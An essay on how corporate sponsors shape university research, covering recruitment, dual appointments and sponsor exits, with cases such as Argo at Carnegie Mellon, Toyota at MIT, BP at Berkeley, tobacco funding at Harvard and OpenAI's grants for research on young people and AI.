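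Anonymous surveys can detect some self-censorship, though people may not admit it even to themselves. A better method is to have researchers register their questions and planned analyses before they start, then check which results never appeared. Early drafts and student theses can show whether a blunt conclusion became a vague one. If that happened more often just before a company decided whether to renew funding, self-censorship would be a likely cause.

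### When nobody funds the question

OpenAI made two commitments to research on young people in late 2026, with different publication terms. One, made in September, offered $5 million for studies of teenagers and AI, in grants of up to $1 million each. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) encourages researchers to publish but does not require them to. Grant recipients must send OpenAI a final report, and an update in early 2027 with early findings "where appropriate". OpenAI may therefore learn of a result that the public never sees. The University of Virginia's agreement with Philip Morris was written to prevent this.

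On 12 November OpenAI announced $2 million for an international research network on AI and children. Research teams will keep control of their conclusions, and the network will publish its findings even when they are negative or inconclusive, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. These terms are much stronger. Suppose ten teams test a parental control and only two find that it works. A duty to publish all ten results prevents parents from seeing only the two favourable ones and thinking the control is reliable.

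Freedom to publish cannot produce results on questions that nobody studied. Suppose one programme funds 20 studies, none of them on whether chatbots make children dependent, and publishes them all. A second programme also funds 20 studies, five of them on dependence, but its sponsor suppresses two of those five. Parents would still learn more about dependence from the second programme, because it published three studies on the subject.

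A panel of internal experts and advisers chooses which projects receive the grants for research on teenagers. The criteria include whether a study complements OpenAI's own research agenda and whether it can produce trustworthy findings, even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. The rules therefore allow awkward questions, but OpenAI decides which of them to fund.

The $2 million will go towards shared tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. These tools could be very useful to researchers with no connection to OpenAI, who could then compare results across countries. Whoever designs them will also influence what many later studies can find. If a standard questionnaire covers how long children use a chatbot and how they feel afterwards, but not whether the chatbot urged them to keep talking, researchers who rely on it will miss that behaviour, even if they publish everything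 they learn.

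## When a centre shares its staff with the sponsor

A sponsor can influence a centre through the people who work there, even if the contract gives it no say over topics or papers. It can do this through dual appointments, in which one person works for the university and the company at the same time, or by hiring the centre's staff or students.

A professor who spends part of the week at the sponsor learns which problems its engineers are stuck on, and may come to find those problems the most interesting. The same professor chooses doctoral students, suggests their projects and comments on their drafts, so the company can influence the students' research without asking for anything. Harvard Medical School tells its faculty to disclose all outside jobs, including unpaid ones, and warns that "allegiance to the company" may influence their judgement in research.

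Disclosure is the usual safeguard. In *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021), Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin stated that he was also the paid executive director of Sony AI America, on terms the university had approved. Readers can take the connection into account, but they still cannot tell whether the university or the company had more influence on the choice of topic.

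Recruitment can shift a university's research away from the company's main interest or towards it. When a company hires professors, the university loses people in the field that interests the company most, so its remaining research shifts towards other subjects. But students have a reason to choose subjects that lead to jobs. Suppose a centre has eight researchers working on how cars recognise objects and four on proving that software is safe. If a company hires four of the object recognition researchers, that subject falls from two-thirds of the centre's work to half. If most new students then choose object recognition because it pays well, its share will rise again.

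### Argo's centre at Carnegie Mellon

In June 2019 Argo AI, a self-driving car company, promised Carnegie Mellon University $15 million over five years for a new research centre. Spice (2019) announced the centre in *Carnegie Mellon, Argo AI Form Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research* as a sponsored research partnership that would publish its findings in the open scientific literature. Linder (2019) reported in *Argo AI to invest $15M in research lab at CMU* that the centre's software would also be open source, so Argo's rivals could use it.

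Argo already had close ties to Carnegie Mellon. Its chief executive, Bryan Salesky, had worked for years at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, which does contract research for government and industry. Brett Browning, an Argo vice-president, had spent more than 12 years on the robotics centre's senior faculty, according to *Argo AI, CMU developing autonomous vehicle research center* (Crowe, 2019).

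Deva Ramanan, the new centre's principal investigator, was an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon and also led machine learning at Argo, the company paying for the centre's research. Carnegie Mellon named both posts in its announcement but did not explain how Ramanan would divide his time or who would decide if the two employers' interests conflicted.

The arrangement benefited the university. Argo gave students access to its vehicles and to data from its whole fleet, which they could hardly have collected themselves. A professor with a post at the company can also find out which objects its test cars fail to recognise, while an outsider has to guess.

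Students also gained a route to jobs. Martial Hebert, director of the university's Robotics Institute, expected the centre to train "top talent for Argo and the rest of the industry". Former master's students of the university's DRIVE Lab went to Argo but also to Cruise, Zoox, Apple and Bosch.

But access to data also affected how the centre described its purpose. According to its Carnegie Mellon University web page, academics lacked the data and vehicles to address "the problems that matter to industry", and universities were better suited to long-term fundamental research. Neither statement mentions problems that matter to pedestrians or regulators but not to the industry, although the three groups' concerns often overlap.

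### What Argo's centre studied

The centre planned to work on how a car recognises its surroundings and decides what to do next. Spice's list of topics included combining data from several sensors, simulating city streets, predicting other road users' behaviour and "robust validation of software". The centre also hoped to help cars cope with winter weather and construction zones. Linder reported that it would explore ethical questions too.

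Self-driving cars raise other safety problems. A company needs convincing evidence that a car is safe before it goes on public roads. Some cars must hand control back to a human driver early enough for the driver to react. After a crash, investigators need a reliable account of what the car detected and did.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Capstone Projects* lists 46 papers by the centre from 2019 to 2022, the year Argo closed. Judging by their titles, most are about perception in a broad sense, such as detecting and tracking objects, estimating distances or reconstructing scenes in 3D. Five are about planning or controlling a vehicle's movements, including one on merging safely into traffic.

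The paper *Low-Shot Validation* comes closest to addressing the problem of proving safety before deployment. It estimates how well software recognises rare categories of object when few labelled examples are available. This is useful because a car may seldom encounter a person in a wheelchair but must recognise one. However, the test covers only one component, so it does not show that the whole car is safe.

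No title mentions handover, crash reporting, weather or ethics. This is weak evidence of a gap, because a paper on detecting objects may include tests in snow that its title doesn't mention. A robotics institute might also leave crash reporting to lawyers and engineers elsewhere, and handover matters less to a company that wants to remove the driver. Carnegie Mellon had a separate driving laboratory with General Motors, which may have covered these topics even if Argo's centre did not.

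Ramanan was an author of 30 of the 46 papers, so a large part of the centre's work was his own. He had specialised in visual recognition long before Argo existed, and won a leading prize in computer vision in 2009. This looks more like industrial selection than a change of direction, because Argo backed an expert in perception and the centre mostly studied perception. Argo may not have paid for all of this work, because Ramanan also had support from US government agencies, Intel and Google, according to DARPA's *Dr Deva Ramanan*.

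Some of the centre's work had little obvious value to a taxi or delivery business. The centre supported Ramanan and Andrew Saba while they worked on self-driving race cars, according to the acknowledgements in *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024). Other papers on the list were about general machine learning methods. This suggests that the researchers had considerable freedom within their field, despite Ramanan's post at Argo.

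Argo's data could influence research topics well beyond the centre. About a week before the announcement, the company released Argoverse, a public collection of maps and driving data. A larger successor, *Argoverse 2* (2023), was designed for research on perception and forecasting. It includes 250,000 traffic scenes of 11 seconds each, or about 764 hours. According to *Trajectory Mamba* (2025), software uses the first five seconds of a scene to predict how road users will move in the next six. Researchers anywhere can use these recordings to improve such predictions, but they would be of little use for studying how a distracted person takes back control of the car.

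### Toyota's centres at Stanford and MIT

In 2015, Toyota set up two centres, one at Stanford and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and presented them as safety research. It promised about $50 million over five years, split equally between them, with an "immediate goal of helping eliminate traffic casualties" (Toyota, 2015). In *Toyota pouring $50 million into Stanford, MIT research centers*, Fox Business described the same money as an attempt to gain an edge in the race to replace human drivers.

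The centres' early plans fit Toyota's description better. MIT's researchers wanted the driver to pay attention at all times, with an automated system ready to step in to prevent an accident, according to I-Connect007's *CSAIL Joins with Toyota on $25M Research Center for Autonomous Cars*. Stanford News' *Stanford, Toyota to collaborate on AI research effort* reports that Stanford's centre planned to study how a person and a computer could share control.

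Toyota-CSAIL Joint Research Center's *Projects* describes 25 projects at MIT, which address all three of the wider safety problems. One team worked on proving mathematically that driving software is safe. Another designed an interlock, a small set of trusted components that switches the car to a cautious mode when the rest of the system starts to fail. A third project was called *Driver Perception and the Car-to-Driver Handoff*. *The Car Can Explain!* aimed to make cars give police, insurers and victims an accurate account of an accident.

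The comparison with Argo's centre is imperfect because MIT's list covers planned projects, while Carnegie Mellon's covers finished papers. MIT's list also includes several projects that have little to do with road safety, such as a four-legged robot and touch sensors for robot hands. Even so, the MIT centre shows that a company will sometimes pay for research on proof of safety, handover and accountability.

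Each centre's emphasis matched its sponsor's business. Toyota sells cars to human drivers, so it had a commercial reason to study how people and automated systems share control. Argo was developing self-driving cars. The researchers' specialities matter too, since MIT's team included experts in checking software. Two centres are too few to separate their influence from that of the sponsors' interests.

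Toyota also shared staff with the universities, though not always through dual appointments. It attached its own researchers to MIT's projects as liaisons, according to the Toyota-CSAIL Joint Research Center's *Annual Review* (2019). It later went further in a university programme that it expanded in 2021, where each of the 34 projects had a Toyota researcher as co-investigator, according to Toyota's *Three Projects Show How TRI's University Research Program Could Change the Future*. A liaison can tell academics how the company's cars fail in practice, but also make some questions seem more practical than others.

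The MIT professor John Leonard took leave to help direct research at Toyota's institute. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* reports that, while on leave, he argued at an online MIT forum for technology that helps human drivers and doubted that fully automated cars would spread quickly. Toyota was developing a system to help drivers in this way. Leonard said he personally believed deeply in helping drivers, and Toyota may have wanted him because he already held that belief.

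### Uber and the robotics centre

In February 2015, four years before Argo's centre opened, Uber announced a partnership with Carnegie Mellon to research mapping, vehicle safety and self-driving technology with professors and students. Uber then hired four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians from the National Robotics Engineering Center, according to Reuters' *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). Fortune (2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, gave the same total but counted six principal investigators and 34 engineers.

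The robotics centre had employed about 140 people. Those who left included the director and several programme directors, according to Higher Ed Dive. Federal money was also at risk because agencies had awarded it for projects led by departing scientists, TribLIVE reported. The centre still had $13 million in contracts, plus federal grants, but too few senior staff to oversee them, according to The Robot Report.

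In September 2015 Uber gave Carnegie Mellon $5.5 million for a professor's chair and three graduate fellowships. Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Here's why Uber just gave $5.5M to Carnegie Mellon*, noted the irony of Uber donating to the robotics department it had nearly gutted. Herman Herman, the robotics centre's new director, thought Uber wanted to make amends. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor, pointed out that Uber also had an interest in good relations with its best source of recruits.

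By March 2016 Uber and Carnegie Mellon had not worked together on a single project, including their planned work on vehicle safety. Uber had instead got the expertise it wanted by employing the experts. No clause had restricted the safety work, and no sponsor had vetoed it.

Uber's partnership with the University of Arizona went differently. Uber paid for research there on mapping and safety but hired none of the college's staff and made no gift, according to the dean of optical sciences. The Arizona research was already under way when Reuters reported that the Carnegie Mellon partnership had stalled.

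Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre recovered only partly in the first year. By March 2016 it had hired ten people and was back to about 100 staff, according to Fontaine's *CMU robotics center rebuilding staff after 'Uber crisis'*. Reuters reported that the centre's yearly project income had averaged $27 million and would fall to $14 million, then rise to $17 million the year after. Fontaine reported a smaller fall, to $17 million or $18 million. On Reuters' figures, the $13 million fall was more than twice Uber's gift.

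Andrew Moore, dean of computer science, said the centre had not abandoned any research. The centre won four federal contracts, worth about $11 million over three years, for wheels that turn into tracks, automated testing of critical software, aircraft with smaller crews and robots that monitor sorghum. None was for self-driving cars on public roads. This fits the idea that when a company recruits from a university, the university moves away from that company's subject. But the centre had long worked on defence and farming, so the contracts don't prove that its agenda changed.

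Moore was "very happy" with how things had turned out, and the university expanded its master's degrees in robotics by a third, partly in response to the departures. Recruitment delayed the joint work but did not end the relationship, and by 2019 Uber was paying for projects on campus.

### AI companies and university researchers

Uber hired from one robotics centre, but AI companies recruit from universities worldwide. In 2011, about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs went to companies and 42 per cent to universities. By 2022, 71 per cent went to companies and 20 per cent to universities, according to Stanford AI Index figures reproduced in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The article also cites The Atlantic's rough count of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

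The pay gap between companies and universities has grown very large. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, found that the best-paid 1 per cent of company scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. AI academics have also begun to earn more of their income from second jobs. These jobs are not necessarily with a sponsor, but they make divided loyalties more common.

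Companies and universities also write many papers together. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined research on how computers process language and found that about 28 per cent of the papers had an author affiliated with a company, but fewer than 3 per cent came from companies alone. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author therefore also had an author from outside industry. These figures include collaborations between people with one employer each, so they do not show how many people held two posts.

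Some professors first join AI companies on leave, which keeps their university posts open. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind this way in March 2026, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Two professors from Stanford's business school are away this year, and its dean worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). A professor who keeps supervising doctoral students while on leave has, in practice, a dual appointment.

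Safety researchers may move to companies for reasons other than pay. According to 爱范儿, Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined DeepMind because she needed the data, computing power and budget to do safety research on the most capable models. If that work can't be done at a university, her move may have increased the total amount of safety research, even if it reduced the amount done at Berkeley.

Recruitment can also bring new people into the field. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who had just won the most prestigious award in mathematics, announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Hiring a mathematician for safety work takes little or nothing from university safety research, whereas hiring the head of a safety centre could stop several projects, so the number of professors who leave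 is a poor measure of the effect on the field.

Researchers tend to publish less after they move to industry. Those who moved permanently published 65 per cent fewer papers a year and filed 530 per cent more patents than similar people who changed jobs within academia, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of Akcigit and colleagues' study. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimated that moves to top technology firms reduced the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. Both studies cover AI in general, and the loss of safety papers could be smaller because companies may be more willing to publish safety research than research that would help competitors.

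Miserocchi and colleagues also found evidence that students have good reason to consider what companies want. They compared people who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar people who had papers rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within three years by two to six percentage points. A student who hopes for such a job can improve the odds by choosing a topic that the conference favours, without speaking to a sponsor. The study does not show how many students do this, or whether safety topics gain or lose as a result.

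People who leave also take knowledge that governments and the public need. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise to govern what AI companies build. A professor inside a company may understand its models far better than before, but cannot easily advise a regulator on whether to restrict them.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the exchange could work well if academics spent time in industry, learned things they could not learn on campus and brought them back to their students. For AI safety, that could include first-hand knowledge of how the companies' internal models fail. But Gonzalez expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it would be hard to give up the companies' resources for a university with very little equipment. About 70 per cent of the American AI researchers who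 earlier left universities for companies were still in industry five years later, which supports his expectation.

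## What happens when the sponsor leaves

A university can usually replace a professor who leaves for industry, but replacing a sponsor that paid most of a centre's budget is harder because the centre still has salaries and student places to pay for.

Sponsor exit is the end of a sponsor's support, whether the company decides not to renew, withdraws early or closes. The company may have changed its strategy, run out of money, reached the end of an agreed term or disliked the results, and sometimes the university refuses further funding. The cause affects how much warning researchers get and whether they could have kept the money by acting differently. Biologists at Berkeley could not have stopped a sponsor from leaving over low oil prices, but researchers who expect a sponsor to punish a finding can avoid the subject. Many exits have more than one cause, and a company that leaves because it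 dislikes the results has little reason to say so.

### BP's retreat from biofuels

In December 2014, seven years into its ten-year agreement with the Energy Biosciences Institute, BP announced that it would withdraw $75 million of the $500 million it had promised, Investigate Midwest reported. The contract allowed this. IPBiz's *BP pulls plug on funding UC/Berkeley biofuel work* (2015) quotes California Magazine as reporting that BP cut nearly a third of its funding for 2015 and more in the two remaining years, with almost $100 million still unspent.

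These figures imply a much deeper cut than "a third" suggests. If BP had been paying about the contract's minimum of $35 million a year for open research, cutting a third of the 2015 money removed less than $12 million. The other $63 million or so of the cut must have come out of the last two years, when BP had been due to pay about $70 million. That fits an internal Shell email about the institute (Mehta 2017, in *Research Collaboration Agreement UC Berkeley*), which describes BP as having wound its support down to "a very modest investment in one area of biofuels research".

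Most of the loss fell on research into cellulosic fuel, which is made from grasses, wood and other inedible plant material. This work made up more than half of the institute's research, and Chris Somerville, the director, said that it would "be phased out in a timely manner". BP said it still saw good value in the technology but faced tough choices. It planned to concentrate on its sugarcane business in Brazil and open its own research centre in San Diego.

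The cause seems to have been a change in BP's strategy rather than displeasure with Berkeley. BP also put its own cellulosic business up for sale and ended a programme to make diesel from sugar with commercial partners, according to Biofuels Digest's *BP to make major job cuts, sell assets as energy prices fall*. Christopher Rao, who led an institute project at the University of Illinois, blamed the fall in oil prices and BP's weak finances after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The company still faced a fine of up to $13.7 billion for the spill.

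Good results did not protect the research. Rao's group had been planning pilot-scale demonstrations of two technologies, and he thought these demonstrations would have shown BP what its investment had achieved.

Estimates of the job losses differ by a factor of ten. California Magazine put them at 150, including postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and support staff. That would be about a quarter of the institute's workforce of more than 560. Susan Jenkins, the institute's managing director, told Investigate Midwest that roughly 15 postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley would not get to finish their work. Both figures could be right, because Jenkins counted only one kind of job on one campus. The University of Illinois declined to disclose its losses. Neither estimate shows how many doctoral students changed topic or left without a degree.

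The institute survived by finding other sponsors. In March 2017 Shell agreed to pay $25 million over five years, or $5 million a year, which was a seventh of BP's annual minimum for open research. BP had paid for biofuels research, while Shell wanted work on solar and wind power, energy storage, new uses for natural gas and the computer modelling of materials. Shell also planned to "embed" its own scientists at Berkeley.

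Ajay Mehta, the Shell manager who wrote the email, noted that BP had already paid the "huge sunk costs" of the institute's facilities, so Shell's money could go to research. Some of the work on energy crops also continued. According to Sen in *15 Years of IGB*, researchers use the Energy Farm beside the Illinois campus to study switchgrass and varieties of miscanthus, a tall grass.

The Energy & Biosciences Institute now offers each sponsor a separate "firewalled" set of projects, according to its *Sponsoring a Clean Energy Future*. This protects the institute as a whole if one sponsor leaves, but a student whose project is in a single company's set is as exposed to a sponsor's departure as one who worked on BP's cellulosic fuel.

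A replacement sponsor can also be worse than the one that left. The Framingham Heart Study, which followed more than 5,000 people, had uncovered causes of heart disease with money from the US government and the American Medical Association. In 1970 the association decided to stop paying, and a government committee recommended ending the study's clinical examinations. Their withdrawal gave the tobacco industry an opening. The industry's research council then supported the study to gain control of its data and of how the results were analysed and released, according to the University of California, San Francisco (2010).

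### Argo's collapse

BP remained in business and could phase out its payments over three years. Argo AI shut down suddenly in late October 2022, three years and four months after it promised Carnegie Mellon $15 million over five years. Argo had planned to have a car that could drive itself in limited conditions by 2021, but missed that target and could not find new investors, according to Popular Science's *A major player in the AV space is hitting the brakes*. Ford and Volkswagen, its main backers, then stopped funding it.

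If Argo's instalments were equal, it had paid the university about $10 million and left $5 million unpaid. The actual amount is undocumented. Neither Carnegie Mellon nor Argo appears to have published an account of what happened to the centre's students and unfinished projects. The university's standard terms would have required 60 days' notice, but Argo may have negotiated different ones.

Some of the work outlasted the company. The paper on self-driving race cars appeared in 2024, and researchers were still using Argo's public driving data in 2025. The students may also have been able to move to other funded research. Deva Ramanan, who led the centre, had several other funders, and Spice mentioned related research at Carnegie Mellon for General Motors, Uber and other transport companies. But investment in new companies was falling generally in 2022, so support from other sponsors in the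 same industry was uncertain.

Ford kept working on automation but turned to systems that follow a lane or change lanes without being fully self-driving. How a driver takes back control matters a great deal for such systems, yet the topic appears in no title on the Argo centre's list of papers. A centre founded on Ford's 2022 plans might have had quite a different research agenda from one founded on Argo's 2019 plans.

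Argo failed despite being known for taking pedestrians and other vulnerable road users more seriously than its rivals did, according to Streetsblog USA's *Why the Argo Shut Down Is a Bad Sign*. Edward Niedermeyer, an author and podcast host who covers the industry, said that Argo had done things the right way and was "kind of punished for it". One company's failure is not enough to show that caution hurts a business, but it does show that a sponsor committed to safety can still close and stop funding research.

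### Agreements that ran out

A fixed term gives researchers more warning that funding may end. BP supported Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative for 25 years, most recently under a five-year contract that expired at the end of 2025. Princeton researchers alone decided how to spend the money, so a centre can be free of its sponsor's control and still lose its funding.

Stephen Pacala, director of the Carbon Mitigation Initiative, said neither Princeton nor BP wanted to continue. In The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton and BP agree to end 25-year funding for Carbon Mitigation Initiative*, he said the consequences would be a cut in funding for component projects, "many of which will continue", and the loss of an annual meeting. The initiative's website listed 19 lead researchers and 55 research staff and students. Jonathan Levine, one of the lead researchers, said other money would support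 the work in the new year, but that some researchers' contracts would not be renewed.

Pacala and Levine may both have been right, because a professor with several grants loses only part of a research programme when a sponsor leaves, while a researcher on a fixed-term contract can lose their job. Levine hoped to find another sponsor eventually, but the initiative had none when he spoke. Public money was not dependable either. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce had announced that it would end about $4 million in funding for climate research at Princeton.

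It is unclear why nobody renewed the contract. Its expiry allowed both sides to leave without giving a reason, and BP did not answer the newspaper's questions. Princeton had sold its fossil fuel investments in 2022, and student activists had pressed it for years to cut ties with BP. In 2024 congressional Democrats accused the company of using the partnership to argue for policies such as carbon capture while refusing to invest in them at scale. The university may have grown tired of the controversy, or BP may have lost interest in the research.

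Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is a closer match for an AI safety centre, although its sponsor was not a technology company. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit safety organisation, committed $7 million over three years and ran the centre jointly with the university, according to Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI*. The first projects began at six universities in spring 2022, according to CASMI's home page. If the three years started then, the original funding ran out around spring 2025.

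Underwriters Laboratories and Northwestern do not appear to have announced a renewal or a closure, and CASMI's home page still names the sponsor. Its news page carried several items a month during 2024, including an innovation award that November, but in July 2026 the newest item was from December 2024. This is weak evidence that the centre wound down, because most of the 2024 items were the director's comments on current events, and he may have stopped writing them. Papers published since 2025 that acknowledge new grants from the centre would be better evidence that it was still active.

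### The tobacco project at Harvard

A sponsor's displeasure is the hardest reason for its departure to establish, even in a case with a large collection of internal documents. In 1972 the American cigarette companies began paying for a research programme on lung and heart disease at Harvard Medical School, led by Gary Huber, a chest physician. They agreed to fund it for five years and in 1977 added three more. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes the historian Robert Proctor, who put the total at $7 million over eight years.

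In November 1977, after the extension, Huber reported that tobacco smoke had reduced or destroyed 21 per cent of the lung walls of laboratory rats. *Smoking Linked To Emphysema In Lab Rats* (Tyson, 1977) reported that the damage met the definition of emphysema in people. In 1978 Huber announced that low-tar cigarettes were probably no safer than others, because smokers held the smoke in their lungs for longer. This threatened the companies' main way of reassuring their customers. Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris, advised the company to "bite the bullet now and amputate".

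The companies ended their sponsorship in 1979, and their phase-out payments ran to March 1980. Huber later testified that industry lawyers had met him in a Boston hotel and said the research was "getting too close to some things". Federal judge Gladys Kessler gave the same reason for the end of the funding in her ruling against the tobacco companies.

SourceWatch's *Gary L Huber*, a wiki page very hostile to him, complicates this account. It quotes a memo from April 1975 in which an official at the cigarette maker Liggett saw a "substantial possibility that this entire project may wash out". He noted that the company would have to wait because its contractual commitment ran until late 1977. At least one sponsor was therefore thinking of leaving more than two years before the rats developed emphysema. SourceWatch also describes student protests at Harvard and trouble over laboratory space,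 and rejects the "too close" explanation because the industry kept supporting Huber elsewhere. Tobacco lawyers sent $1.68 million for his research in Texas between 1985 and 1996.

Huber's memory is not fully reliable either. He told Frontline's *Dr. Gary Huber* that the industry had approached Harvard and that Harvard at first refused. But Huber wrote to the industry's lobbying group in October 1971 to ask for a meeting, and he later promised the head of the Reynolds tobacco company a programme that would reflect "the needs of the tobacco industry".

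The sponsors' displeasure probably still contributed. The best evidence is Wakeham's advice, because he worked for a sponsor at the time and was responding to the emphysema result. The later payments do not contradict this, because a company can end a line of research and still want to keep a friendly expert.

The companies lost little by leaving. If the three extra years began when the first five ended, the agreement would have run until late 1980, so Harvard lost less than a year of promised funding. Harvard's greater loss was the chance of another extension. Huber had published his results openly and shown them to the sponsors, but his right to publish did not oblige anyone to fund the next study.

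The decision may also have harmed research that the companies were not funding. In a letter protesting it, Huber asked how four major grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, could "now be terminated". He told Frontline that the agency had ended up paying more than the industry. If the agency's projects shared staff and laboratories with the tobacco programme, losing the industry's money could have ended research that the agency still wanted.

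Testifying against the companies, Huber estimated that the end of the project set science back ten or fifteen years. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the companies already knew cigarette smoke caused emphysema in animals. By his account, they could have saved as much time by sharing what they knew.

### Toyota and Southern Illinois University

In January 2010 David Gilbert, who taught car technology at Southern Illinois University, found that he could make a Toyota accelerate by interfering with its electronics, without the car's computer registering a fault. Toyota was then recalling millions of cars and blamed unintended acceleration on sticking pedals and floor mats. Gilbert reported his discovery to the company and the road safety regulator, then testified to Congress.

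Two Toyota employees soon resigned from an advisory board at the university, and the company withdrew offers to fund two internships, according to the Associated Press' *The Professor Who Battled Toyota And Survived*. A third employee, a graduate of the university, wrote to its chancellor that Gilbert should not work there, and mentioned a $100,000 donation. The chancellor replied that the university took the matter very seriously because of its "very strong desire to maintain our relationship with Toyota", but also defended the faculty's right to research and publish independently.

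Toyota did not leave, although Democracy Now!'s *Toyota Cuts Funding to School After Professor Exposed Vehicle Flaws* (2010) made it sound as if it had. Toyota replied that its support for the university had not changed and that it had given about $200,000 in grants, as well as cars, parts and annual scholarships. It said it had cut internships at many universities because of the economy, that the two board members had resigned to avoid any appearance of influence, and that the complaint came from a personal email account.

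The explanation for the internships is plausible, and one could check it by comparing when Toyota cancelled places at other universities with the date of Gilbert's testimony. Toyota also objected on scientific grounds, arguing that Gilbert had re-engineered and rewired the car's signals to produce the effect. A sponsor is entitled to dispute a finding, and Gilbert was not wholly independent, since a safety consultancy had hired him to study electronic throttles.

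The emails are better evidence of what people feared. Omar Trinidad, an assistant professor who worked with Gilbert, asked his head of department before the testimony whether the findings could hurt his chances of a permanent post. The head told him well-supported work would help his career. Nobody from Toyota appears to have threatened Trinidad. Gilbert did not withdraw his claims. He said he never felt his job was in danger, though he sometimes felt he was standing alone.

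### When the university refuses

A university can also end the relationship. In the mid-1990s the Journal of the American Medical Association urged medical schools and researchers to refuse tobacco money, which it thought gave the companies "an appearance of credibility". Two journals of the American Lung Association stopped accepting papers from tobacco-funded research, according to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*.

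A university that refuses new grants can let students finish on the old ones, but a journal's ban on company-funded work can shut out research that a student has already done with money a supervisor accepted years earlier.

A university can also refuse a sponsor's money much more easily when it has received little of it. The University of Cape Town had received less than $25,000 from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World when it turned down the rest. A centre whose sponsor pays dozens of staff would first have to find other funding for them, which makes leaving hardest for the universities that depend most on a company.

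### What a year's notice leaves unpaid

Suppose a sponsored centre takes on four doctoral students in each of its first three years. Each student needs $100,000 a year for five years. At the end of year 3 the sponsor gives 12 months' notice, and the centre stops recruiting. The sponsor's money runs out at the end of year 4.

| Students who started in | Years paid for | Years still needed | Shortfall for four students |
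|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 | 1 | $400,000 |
| Year 2 | 3 | 2 | $800,000 |
| Year 3 | 2 | 3 | $1,200,000 |

The shortfall is 24 student-years, or $2.4 million, out of a total cost of $6 million. With 60 days' notice, as in Carnegie Mellon's standard terms, the shortfall would be about $3.4 million. The sponsor would have to give four years' notice for its funding to last until every student finishes.

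Even a firm five-year agreement covers a full five-year doctorate only for students who start in its first year. If the sponsor in this example had promised and provided five years of funding, the centre would still have been $1.2 million short. A three-year commitment like the one at Northwestern is too short to cover a five-year doctorate.

Few universities would dismiss the 12 students. Some students would support themselves by teaching, and others would join a professor who still had a grant. But changing supervisor often means changing topic. A student who was testing whether a car detects wheelchairs might finish with a thesis on warehouse robots. The university could then report that nobody had lost a place, even if all the safety research had stopped.

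### The threat of leaving

A sponsor that might leave can influence a centre for years, even while it stays. How much influence it has depends on how much money it has yet to provide.

A company can give a university centre $10 million at once, or $2 million a year for five years with the option not to renew each year. If a researcher at the centre completes a study at the end of the first year that the company will dislike, the centre could lose the remaining $8 million under the yearly arrangement, but the company would have no money left to withhold if it had made the single gift.

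Suppose publishing the study raises the chance of the sponsor leaving at the next renewal from 10 to 30 per cent, and that a sponsor that renews then will stay to the end. Publishing would reduce the centre's expected funding by 20 per cent of $8 million, or $1.6 million, which would pay for three whole doctorates in the previous example. The sponsor would still stay in 70 per cent of cases, so a list of exits would miss most of the cases in which the director felt pressure.

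On the same assumptions, a centre that intends to publish regardless can expect $7.6 million from the renewable arrangement (the first $2 million plus 70 per cent of the other $8 million). It would do better to accept any single gift above $7.6 million, even one smaller than the full $10 million on offer. But a company unsure of a new centre may offer far less than that up front, and a small gift might not be enough to do the research.

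A single gift mostly postpones the problem. As the money runs down, a director who hopes for another $10 million has even more to lose from an unwelcome study than one facing a first yearly renewal. A binding term similarly delays the problem. It kept Liggett paying for the Harvard project after the company had begun to think about leaving.

Most documented exits had causes other than unwelcome findings. BP left Berkeley when it retreated from biofuels, and Argo ran out of backers. Softening a paper would not have kept either sponsor. Researchers might have improved their chances of keeping the funding by working on whatever the company needed most, since BP kept funding one area of biofuels after dropping the rest. A director who remembers such a cut has a reason to move the next projects closer to the sponsor's business, even if the sponsor has never objected to a result.

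A sponsor's departure does more visible harm than the threat of it, mostly to students and junior staff. But the threat probably has more influence on the choice of research topics, because it is present before every renewal, while a sponsor can leave only once. There is little direct evidence for this. At Southern Illinois, administrators worried about the reaction of a company that had given about $200,000 over many years, but Gilbert testified anyway.

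## What AI companies fund at universities

BP, Argo and the cigarette companies each paid for so much of a centre's work that leaving could damage it. As of early December 2026, no university centre that studies the safety of general AI models is known to get most of its money from one company.

The true number could be higher. Centres seldom publish a breakdown of their budgets, so one that lists several donors might get almost all its money from one of them. A small centre might also never have made the news, but one as large as BP's institute at Berkeley would be hard to miss.

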